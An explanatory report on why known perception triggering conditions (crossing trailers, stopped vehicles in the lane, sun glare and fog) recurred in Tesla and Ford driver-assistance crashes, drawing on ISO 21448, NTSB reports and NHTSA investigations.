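# Why foreseeable perception triggering conditions recurred across automated driving crashes

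## What is a triggering condition, and when does it count as foreseeable?

Driving automation uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. It reached ordinary car buyers in the 2010s as driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, and driverless taxis such as Waymo's now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Both kinds of system have crashed in conditions that had already been described in writing, such as a truck across the road, a stopped vehicle in the lane, or low sun shining into the camera. Safety engineers call such a condition a triggering condition. Whether a developer could have foreseen it depends on what had been written about it and when.

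### Levels, limits and the two American agencies

Most of the industry sorts driving automation by the six levels, 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a professional body of engineers. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, defines both in plain terms. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged in driving throughout. A Level 4 system does all the driving in certain circumstances and watches the road itself. The people inside are passengers and don't have to be ready to take over.

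Those "certain circumstances" are the operational design domain (ODD), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines as the specific conditions under which a given system is designed to function. These can be places, times or weather, or properties of the system itself, such as its speed and the range of its sensors. A Level 2 system also has an ODD, perhaps divided highways with clear lane markings, though its maker may leave it to the driver to notice where the ODD ends.

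Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that brakes when its software predicts an imminent collision. SAE International allows for such features in cars at any level of automation, and from Level 3 upwards it treats crash avoidance as part of the automated system's function. So when a Level 2 car drives into a stopped truck, both the Level 2 system and AEB may have failed.

Two federal agencies produce much of the public evidence on American crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. NHTSA has enforcement powers. In a defect investigation, its staff gather complaints and crash data, question the manufacturer and, if the case goes further, run their own tests. The investigation either leads to a recall or is closed without one. A manufacturer that finds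 a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA, whether or not the agency has investigated. Its recall report describes the defect and the remedy, which is now often an over-the-air software update, and usually includes a chronology of how the company reached its decision. That chronology can be the most useful part of the file for establishing what a developer knew and when.

The mandatory crash report is a third kind of document. NHTSA requires the companies it has served with the order to report certain crashes in which the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report within five days of learning of the crash if someone was killed or sent to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated systems of Level 3 and above, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle was towed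 away, and companies report lesser property damage monthly.

These reports don't prove what happened, because even an alleged crash must be reported. Companies may claim confidentiality for the narrative and for whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, the two entries most useful for identifying the triggering condition. NHTSA also warns on its crash-data page that companies filing under earlier versions of the order sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated ones, and vice versa. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice on renewing the scheme, NHTSA calls it an "early-warning mechanism" and declines to collect near misses because of the burden on companies. A condition can therefore cause a system to fail many times without appearing in this database, if a driver corrects the error each time.

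### From a weakness to a collision

For decades, automotive safety engineering dealt mainly with faults. Its central standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems and assumes that a function is safe when it works as intended. It therefore doesn't cover a camera system that works as built but fails to detect a truck. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known to engineers as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, addresses such cases. An earlier version appeared in 2019, and the 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation.

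The standard describes a chain of causes. For example, a Level 2 car might be travelling along a highway late in the afternoon, with a white van broken down in its lane and the sun low behind the van.

The chain starts with a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness that can cause harm even when no part is broken. Here the camera loses contrast against strong light, and the detection software cannot pick out pale shapes in a washed-out image. ISO would class this as a performance insufficiency, a limit of technical capability. If the engineers had left stationary vehicles out of the requirements, that omission would be an insufficiency of specification.

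The weakness has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it. ISO defines this as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It is usually a combination of factors. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), when a system misses an object, the triggering condition includes both the object and whatever helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. In the scene, the triggering condition is a pale, stationary van with the sun behind it, and the van or the sun alone might not have been enough to activate the weakness.

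This leads to *hazardous behaviour*. The perception software reports the lane as empty, so the car holds its speed towards the van. *Harm* follows only if the rest of the scene allows it and nobody regains control in time. If an attentive driver brakes soon enough, the car doesn't hit the van.

ISO gives an example close to the scene above, in which a Level 2 car has a camera that watches the driver. For someone to be hurt, one triggering condition must cause the car to misperceive the road, the driver must be looking away, and another triggering condition must cause the camera to miss the driver's inattention. ISO calls this inattention indirect misuse because it does not contribute to the car's error and only keeps the driver from braking in response. Switching the system on outside its ODD is direct misuse, even if the car has no means of preventing it, and can itself be a triggering condition.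 This does not excuse the manufacturer, because the standard covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

A triggering condition can also make a system react to a hazard that is not there. In another of ISO's examples, an AEB system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on an open highway. This error is a false positive, while missing the van is a false negative. Engineers who make a detector less prone to false positives generally make it more likely to miss real hazards.

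*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes the standard's definitions as circular, because they explain hazardous behaviour through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then define both by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. Strictly, low sun is a triggering condition for a given car only once someone has established that it makes the car misbehave. Until then, ISO calls it a "potential triggering condition". This matters when studying crashes because a developer that says it did not know of a triggering condition may be right in that narrow sense, even if it had listed the condition as a potential one.

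### Seeing and deciding

Engineers commonly divide a driving system into sensing, planning and acting, and ISO 21448 has separate clauses for weaknesses in planning algorithms and for weaknesses in sensors and actuators. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) covers only the planner, which shows that a system can be dangerous even when nothing is wrong with its sensing.

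In the van example, it is a perception failure if the software never registers the van or registers it as an overhead sign. If the software places and labels the van correctly but predicts that it is about to pull away, and the car keeps going and hits it, that is a planning failure. The wreck looks the same in both cases, but a better camera would not have helped in the second.

Some weaknesses are partly a limit of the sensor and partly a design decision about what to ignore. Software that combines several sensors needs rules for which signals to use, and one such rule discards radar echoes from stationary objects so that the car does not brake for every bridge. ISO lists the "heuristics used for fusion" among the possible causes of hazardous behaviour. The distinction between sensor limits and decision errors matters because a published finding that cameras fail in glare is not evidence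 that a planner will misjudge a vehicle the sensors have detected clearly, even if both weaknesses lead to similar collisions.

### What counts as known

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers them Area 1 (known and not hazardous), Area 2 (known and hazardous), Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) and Area 4 (unknown and not hazardous). The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3, partly by finding unknown hazards.

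A developer's obligations change when a scenario moves from unknown to known. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, and to prove by statistical testing that the risk of unknown ones is low enough. A large test mileage is therefore a fair way to address scenarios the developer hasn't thought of, but a poor way to address stopped vehicles if the developer had already listed them as a known scenario.

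In its definitions, ISO allows that an insufficiency can be "known or unknown at a given point in the system lifecycle", and it applies "reasonably foreseeable" only to misuse. The definitions contain no test for when a developer should have foreseen a perception weakness. The best substitute is dated evidence that someone had identified the condition before the crash. Four kinds of evidence recur, and they differ in whose knowledge they prove and how closely they match the condition in the crash.

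A **prior incident** is usually the most specific evidence of foreseeability, because it has a known place, speed, object and lighting condition. An incident involving the developer's own vehicle shows what the developer knew from the day it heard of the incident, while a competitor's incident shows only what was public from the date of the news story or NTSB report. The competitor may also have used different sensors. Any incident can mislead, because the planner or the driver may have caused it rather than perception.

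A **manual warning** leaves little doubt about who knew of the condition and by when, because the manufacturer wrote it and the edition is dated. But such warnings are broad. "Bright light may affect the camera" doesn't specify how bright the light must be, how often the problem occurs or what results, and a cautious lawyer may have added it without any test behind it.

A **research result** can be precise, sometimes specifying the angle of the sun or the percentage of missed detections. It shows what the field knew, but not that a particular developer had read the paper or that a production system had the same weakness as the laboratory model.

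A **standard** reflects what a committee of industry experts could agree on, so a large manufacturer can't easily claim it didn't know. It is also the slowest of the four to appear and often the vaguest. ISO 21448 mentions weather, sensors blocked by ice, uncommon road signs and inattentive Level 2 drivers, but it can't count as prior notice for a crash in 2016 because its first version came out three years later.

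We also need a rule for deciding whether a crash matches an earlier document. Engineers analyze classes of scene, such as a stationary vehicle in the lane in low sun, because nobody can foresee a particular van on a particular evening. If the class is as broad as "something unusual ahead", every crash counts as foreseeable, and if it is narrow enough to specify the ladder on the van's roof, none does. A sensible class is one that an engineer could have written a test for before the crash. It also helps to take the description from the earlier document first and then check whether the crash fits it, because starting from the crash invites hindsight bias, which makes almost any earlier document look like a warning.

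### How a known condition comes back

Recurrence means a further failure on a condition already on record, and it comes in three kinds. When the failure recurs at the **same developer**, the company already had the first case in its own files. When it recurs at **another developer**, the argument that it was foreseeable depends on whether the first case was public and whether the two systems were alike enough for the lesson to carry over. When it recurs **after a repair**, the developer had clearly recognised some problem, so ignorance of the general problem no longer explains the failure. The repair may still have addressed the wrong weakness, for example the driver's attention when the weakness lay in detection. A crash can belong to more than one kind.

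None of this shows what went wrong inside the company. A safety analysis can miss a triggering condition in four ways, each corresponding to a step in ISO 21448.

A potential triggering condition may **never be listed** because the engineers searching for such conditions did not think of it or did not look at the sources where it appeared.

A triggering condition may be **listed but rated too low**. Engineers commonly rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can avoid it, and a wrong estimate of any of these can make the rating too low.

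A triggering condition may be **listed and assigned to the driver**. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, examines a case of this sort. A Level 2 hands-off feature switches on because its perception system misclassifies the car as inside its ODD. The conventional fault-based analysis gave the feature the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, on the ground that the driver remains responsible for control. The paper then analyses the same feature under ISO 21448 and identifies a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

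A triggering condition may also be **listed and accepted**, meaning the developer knows of the failure, judges the remaining risk tolerable and releases the system anyway. This is not misconduct in itself, because ISO 21448 calls for the absence of *unreasonable* risk and has developers set criteria for how much risk may remain. The standard also includes alternatives, such as changing the system or restricting where or when it operates, so a developer that accepts a known failure has normally passed over at least one other option.

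These four look identical from the crash alone. When a car hits a stopped van in low sun, the company behind it may never have considered that condition or may have discussed it at length. Telling these apart requires internal documents, which mostly stay private unless an investigator or a court obtains them.

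## What was already known about crossing trucks and stopped vehicles?

Two pairs of fatal American crashes can be compared with the public documents that preceded them. In 2016 and 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a trailer crossing the road. In early 2024, eight days apart, two Fords running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit vehicles stopped in a highway lane.

### Two cars under two trailers

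On a clear afternoon in May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck coming the other way turned left across its lanes. The car hit the right side of the semitrailer and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017) is the full investigation report.

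NHTSA opened a defect investigation the following month. Data from the car showed that Autopilot was on, that AEB gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver did nothing to avoid the truck. His last recorded action, less than two minutes before impact, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. It had sensed force from his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the report on the two Ford crashes.

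NTSB traced the probable cause to both drivers. The truck driver failed to yield, and the car driver relied so heavily on the automation that he did not react. Autopilot's design contributed because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and the system could not do so, according to the NTSB findings listed in the European Transport Safety Council's summary, *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, similarly said that the system "worked as designed", BloombergNEF reported. Under ISO 21448, much of this would count as an insufficiency of specification, since the braking function was not required to handle crossing traffic.

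The second crash came almost three years later. Shortly before dawn on March 1, 2019, a 2018 Model 3 was travelling south at 69 mph on US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, where the limit is 55. A truck leaving a farm slowed for a stop sign without fully stopping and pulled across the highway at about 11 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras. The driver switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, 2.4 seconds after that. For the final 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel. Neither he nor the car braked. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted another 1,680 feet, and the driver died.

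Tesla told NTSB that the camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as it crossed, and that no camera detection matched a radar detection. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) required such a match before it would brake. Tesla also said that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent a match, and that it had not designed the warning and braking functions to react to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. A better camera might therefore not have saved the driver.

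An automatic system would have had roughly two seconds to recognise the trailer and still stop short of it. Security video shows that the truck moved out after another car passed in front of it, about four seconds before the crash. The Tesla was covering about 100 feet a second, so it was at most about 400 feet away when the truck moved. Under the assumptions in NTSB's 2026 report, that a car brakes at 1 g and its brakes take a fifth of a second to build up, a car needs about 180 feet to stop from 69 mph. That left at most about 220 feet in which to recognise the trailer.

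The probable cause was much like the one for Williston, with a truck driver who failed to yield and a car driver who relied too much on the automation. This time NTSB added two contributing factors, that Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and that NHTSA had no method of checking whether manufacturers did so. After Williston, Tesla had changed the timing of its warnings to drivers who take their hands off the wheel. That change addressed the driver's attention rather than the detection of trailers, and it could not have helped here because at 69 mph the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, and Autosteer had been on for less than ten.

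### What NHTSA had said in between

NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston, Florida, crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It explained that automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems across the industry, up to model year 2016, were meant to avoid rear-end collisions and were not designed to work reliably in every type of crash, "including crossing path collisions". The Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Releases Final Findings on Fatal Tesla Collision* quotes the agency's conclusion that braking for a collision like the one in Florida was "outside the expected performance capabilities of the system". In the agency's tests, AEB could avoid most of the staged rear-end crashes, and in most of them the Tesla's cruise control slowed the car enough that AEB wasn't needed.

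This regulatory decision cleared Tesla, because a function that nobody expects to handle crossing traffic isn't defective when it fails to. The decision is also very specific evidence of what was known. It describes the condition and the function that could not handle it, and it concerns the manufacturer of both cars. It came out two years before the Delray Beach crash, so Tesla could not have regarded a crossing trailer as an unknown hazard by then.

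Some facts favor Tesla. In both crashes a truck driver broke the rules of the road first, and NHTSA's analysis depended on the driver paying full attention. The car in the 2019 Delray Beach crash was also a newer model with eight cameras, and NHTSA's statement about AEB covered cars only up to 2016. But Tesla's own explanation of that crash was that the newer functions still weren't designed for crossing traffic.

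### Why these objects are hard to detect

Radar has much the same trouble with stopped cars and crossing trucks, though they look nothing alike to a person. It measures how far away an object is and, from the Doppler shift in the echo, how fast the gap is closing. If a car travels at speed *v* and an object ahead moves away at speed *u*, the gap closes at *v − u*. When a car doing 70 mph follows one doing 60, the closing speed is 10 mph, which nothing fixed to the ground would produce. If the car ahead is stopped, *u* = 0 and the gap closes at 70 mph, as it does for every sign, guardrail and bridge support in view.

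A truck crossing at a right angle hardly moves along the line between it and the radar, so its *u* is also close to zero. At Delray Beach, the trailer's 11 mph would barely have affected the closing speed, and by that measure it was nearly indistinguishable from a roadside pole.

Automotive radar has generally been poor at measuring direction, especially vertically, so at long range it can be hard to distinguish a bridge over the road from a car beneath it by their echoes. The NTSB lists overpasses and bridge abutments as typical sources of false detections, and notes that manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary object. Part of the beam from a radar mounted low on a car may also pass under a trailer. The lower edge of the trailer in the Delray Beach crash was 3.6 feet above the road.

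Cameras are much better at measuring direction, but a single camera doesn't measure distance, so the software has to estimate it from what the object appears to be and how its image grows. Both cues are harder to use in these scenes. Software trained mostly on the backs of vehicles has fewer familiar features to recognize in the long, flat side of a trailer, which has no tail lights facing the camera and open road visible below.

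The growth of an obstacle's image is a weak signal until the approaching car is close. An object of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of about *w/d* radians, and when the gap closes at speed *v*, that angle grows at *wv/d²*. When a car approaches a six-foot-wide vehicle at 75 mph, the rate is about 0.15 degrees per second at 500 feet. At 200 feet it is almost one degree per second, but by then the approaching car is slightly too close to stop in time.

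Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. Suppose that each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle once in a hundred scenes and detects a real one 80 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Requiring agreement then cuts false alarms to one in ten thousand scenes, but it also cuts detection to 64 percent. A manufacturer may prefer that trade-off because a car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy highway can cause a crash.

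### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Both Fords were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with a forward camera and several radars, running the factory-installed version of BlueCruise. BlueCruise combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which Ford had designed not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Both cars were going faster than that, so only AEB could still have braked automatically.

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. At least some of its rear or hazard lights were probably on, judging by a stretched bulb filament and police video. The Ford hit the Honda without braking, and the Honda's driver died.

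It's not known whether the Ford's sensors detected the Honda. The module that should have stored their output saved no data from the crash, and Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might be the reason. Two other recorders show only that AEB was switched on and never requested braking.

The driver was following directions on the center screen to a charging station, and the car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for one second in total. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier, which suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided it. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk. The NTSB thought this might explain why he had stopped there, but could not establish it.

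The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, in the left lane of Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down there, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit the Elantra, pushed it into the Prius and killed the drivers of both stopped cars, who were outside their cars or getting out.

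Here the module did record the last two seconds, at five readings a second, and the readings show how late the detection came:

- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar system reported a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and about 15 feet to the right. NTSB thinks this was a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The Elantra was about 209 feet away at the first of these readings, and the system did not report it.
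- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, the system reported no vehicle ahead.
- At 0.4 seconds it reported a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. AEB needed a 5.
- In the last 0.2 seconds it requested a collision warning, which may or may not have reached the driver.

Under the same braking assumptions, the Ford needed about 190 feet to stop. Braking two seconds before impact would have left just enough room, but braking at 49 feet would have made little difference.

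The camera captured the scene, but its software did not recognise what was in it and never reported a threat. A small still image from the camera, taken one second before impact, shows the Elantra in the lane and what appears to be a person standing beside it. NTSB concludes that the late detection most likely came from radar alone, which would explain the low confidence. The Ford may have been tracking the Elantra earlier without the readings showing it, because the module stores only the vehicle that the system has selected as the one ahead.

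This driver was in a much worse state than the one in San Antonio. NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL when she crashed (the legal limit is 0.08), and a laboratory also found THC in her blood. The car's interior camera showed her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel, while the monitoring software classified her as attentive. The Genesis also blocked her view of the stopped cars for an unknown part of the approach. Its driver got around them but then lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road, so the scene was difficult for a human driver too. NTSB still thinks an attentive driver going 45 mph would probably have had time to react.

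The automation did almost the same thing in both crashes. It stayed in its lane, held its speed and did not brake. The official causes differ more. In each case NTSB listed the driver first, for distraction in San Antonio and for alcohol and distraction in Philadelphia, and tied both to overreliance on the system. For San Antonio, it listed the inability of the automation, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to restrain that speed, but not detection. A count of perception failures based only on the statements of probable cause would therefore miss Philadelphia, the crash with the better data.

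Ford replied that the cars had performed as one should expect. It told NTSB that, given the high speed, darkness, stationary target and limits of the industry's sensors, it would not expect current AEB to reach the confidence needed to brake. It also described its caution about false detections as "consistent with the industry". NTSB found no mechanical fault in either car and no open recall or defect investigation, and it agreed that both scenes were probably beyond what the collision-avoidance systems could handle. This answers the charge that the two cars were faulty, but it also means that the limitation was general and that Ford understood it.

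### What the tests and standards covered

Three organisations had been testing AEB and collision warnings for about a decade: NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, an American research body) and Euro NCAP (the European crash-test program). All three included a stopped vehicle in the lane. When Ford built the Mach-Es, NHTSA's program tested braking for a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph and warnings at no more than 45. IIHS also tested at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested at up to about 50. The Mach-E did well in all of these tests.

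Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 75 mph needs about nine times the distance it needs at 25 mph, and its sensors have to recognise the obstacle from much further away. BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph hands-free and up to 113 mph with hands on the wheel. A good score at 25 mph was therefore very weak evidence of how the system would perform at the speeds owners would drive.

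This gap was documented well before the Ford crashes. In 2015, NTSB recommended that NHTSA use test conditions that reflect real-world crashes, and NHTSA later said its 2020 research had shown that higher-speed testing was practicable. NHTSA issued the binding rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash. It requires new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph, in daylight and in the dark. Most vehicles have until September 2029 to comply. In 2024, Euro NCAP began testing how cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, and its October 2025 protocol includes speeds up to about 81 mph.

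The later rules show that engineers can write a test for scenes like approaching a stopped vehicle at highway speed at night. They don't prove that Ford could have built such a system in 2022, and the 2029 deadline suggests that regulators thought the industry still needed time.

Even late or partial braking could have greatly reduced the risk of serious injury. NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit an obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet away. Doecke and others (2020), whose injury study the board cites, put the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. The new standard doesn't guarantee that result, since it sets no minimum speed reduction for cars traveling above 62 mph.

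Crossing trucks have received less attention. In 2020 NTSB observed that the warning and braking systems then on sale were designed and tested for vehicles travelling in the same path as the car. The vehicle tests in the 2024 standard still use rear-end scenarios, so they do not cover a trailer across the road, as at Williston.

### How long the warnings had been on record

Little was on record before the Williston crash. NTSB calls it the first fatal crash involving partial automation, and NHTSA's clearest statement about crossing paths came afterwards. Tesla knew what its braking function was designed to do and had warned owners against using Autopilot on roads with intersections, but no earlier crash of the same kind had publicly shown that limit. The Delray Beach crash did have a precedent in Williston, which involved the same manufacturer, the same type of object and a similar road.

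The closest precedents for the Ford crashes involved Teslas. In January 2018, one using driver assistance ran into the back of a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. Two months later, another struck a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a highway barrier, at about 71 mph, as described in NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The first crash resembles the Ford crashes in what was hit and the second in speed, but the Teslas had different sensors from the Fords. After these and earlier crashes, NTSB sent recommendations to other manufacturers but not to Ford, because Ford made no Level 2 cars at the time.

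The best evidence of what Ford itself knew is the 65 mph cutoff in its cruise control, since nobody would set such a limit without having considered stationary vehicles. The San Antonio crash is not evidence of what Ford knew before the Philadelphia crash, because Ford learned about San Antonio from a post on an owners' forum on March 8, after the Philadelphia crash had happened.

The intervals below start at the earliest of these official findings and investigated crashes. They are minimums, because any earlier warning would lengthen them.

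| Triggering condition | First dated warning | Later crash | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer crossing the road | Williston crash, May 2016 | Delray Beach, March 2019 | 2.8 |
| Crossing-path collision, as a stated limit of AEB | NHTSA's closing report, January 2017 | Delray Beach, March 2019 | 2.1 |
| Stationary vehicle ahead | Culver City crash, January 2018 | San Antonio, February 2024 | 6.1 |
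| Stationary vehicle ahead | Culver City crash, January 2018 | Philadelphia, March 2024 | 6.1 |
| Stationary object struck at over 70 mph | Mountain View crash, March 2018 | San Antonio, February 2024 | 5.9 |
| Stationary object struck at over 70 mph | Mountain View crash, March 2018 | Philadelphia, March 2024 | 5.9 |

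## What was already known about sun glare, fog and dust?

In the Tesla and Ford crashes above, the software failed on a particular object. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes of Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD) in which sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the camera's view of everything ahead. FSD is a Level 2 system that steers on city streets as well as highways.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the notice that opened investigation PE24031, describes four reports of Teslas that entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged and then crashed. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more advanced stage that can end in a recall. The new notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions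 in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covers 3,203,754 cars, including two newer model years.

The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 it was that the system's engineering controls failed to react properly to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was that the system failed to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. Every camera performs poorly in some conditions, so much of the case now depends on whether the car detects when that happens.

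### How light and particles spoil the picture

Software finds a vehicle in an image largely through differences in brightness between the vehicle and its surroundings. Light from a low sun scatters off the windshield and lens, which spreads stray light across the image and weakens those differences. A pixel that receives more light than it can hold records plain white, so any detail there is lost.

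The veil can hide objects well before that point. Photons arrive at random, and the random variation in a photon count is roughly the square root of the count. Suppose a pixel aimed at a dark van collects 100 photons and its neighbour, aimed at the road, collects 200. The difference is 100 and the variation in that difference is about 17, so the edge of the van is clear. If stray sunlight adds 9,000 photons to each pixel, the difference is still 100, but the variation rises to about 135 and hides the edge. Averaging over a hundred such pairs of pixels cuts the variation to about 14, so the software might still find a van that fills much of the image, but it would probably miss a distant one.

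Fog and dust particles between the car and an object scatter some of the object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into it, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility *V* as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent of its original value, so the fraction remaining at distance *d* is about *e*^(−3*d*/*V*). In fog with 500 feet of visibility, a vehicle 150 feet away has about 41 percent of its original contrast, and one 300 feet away has about 17 percent. Software can amplify the remaining contrast, but doing so also amplifies the noise.

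Automotive radar is much less affected by sun glare, fog and dust. Its waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little scattering. Radar also emits its own signal, which sunlight doesn't mask.

### Noticing, deciding and warning in time

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, a design it calls Tesla Vision. It developed a degradation detection system for this design and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to the agency's summary closing the preliminary stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik reported in *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars that had one.

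Such a detector first has to identify the loss. This is difficult because a washed-out image of an occupied lane can look much like an image of an empty one, and the software has no clearer image for comparison. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as large areas of white pixels or lane markings that fade out too close to the car.

The system then needs a threshold for how much loss should trigger an alarm. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds at every sunset and drivers learn to ignore it. Setting it high enough to avoid most false alarms may mean the alarm sounds only when the camera is nearly blind.

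The detector then has to warn the driver early enough to be useful, and in a way that someone looking elsewhere will notice. At 70 mph a car covers 103 feet a second and needs about 185 feet to stop, on the braking assumptions NTSB used for the Ford crashes. If the driver takes two seconds to look up, understand and brake, the warning has to come about 390 feet before the obstacle. If the detector takes another second to reach its threshold, the distance is close to 500 feet. In the fog described above, a vehicle at 500 feet has only 5 percent of its contrast left. The detector therefore has to react to the fog itself, because waiting until the software has trouble with a particular vehicle would make the warning too late.

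In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where FSD either did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late to react. In each of those additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

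### The Arizona crash and the update

On November 28, 2023, blinding sun caused a collision on a highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix, Arizona. Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around the damaged cars, and a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed, killing her, according to a Bloomberg story carried in Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash linked to Tesla's automation. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* gives the car's model year as 2021.

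In the earlier collision, human drivers had failed in the same light, which is evidence against treating the Tesla's failure as unique to the machine. But that collision also left people and stopped cars in the road when the cameras were likely to perform worst.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. NHTSA doesn't say that the report prompted the update, although it refers elsewhere to updates made in response to known crashes. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, and that day isn't public, so the seven-month gap alone doesn't establish that Tesla reported late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes a separate audit of Tesla's reporting, which the agency opened after receiving numerous Tesla reports about crashes that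 had occurred several months or more earlier.

The update addressed the right weakness, but by Tesla's own analysis it might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, and would have made no difference to the other six. Even the three it might have affected could still have happened, since an alert half a second earlier would affect a crash without preventing it.

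It is less clear whether any car crashed after receiving the repair, because as of March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency still wrote that the available data raised concerns about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

The count of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A company with millions of cars finds relevant crashes by searching its records for labels such as "FSD engaged" or "sun glare", so it misses crashes without those labels. If the visibility label came from the degradation detector, the search would miss the crashes in which the detector had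 failed. Nothing public shows whether Tesla's visibility labels came from the detector.

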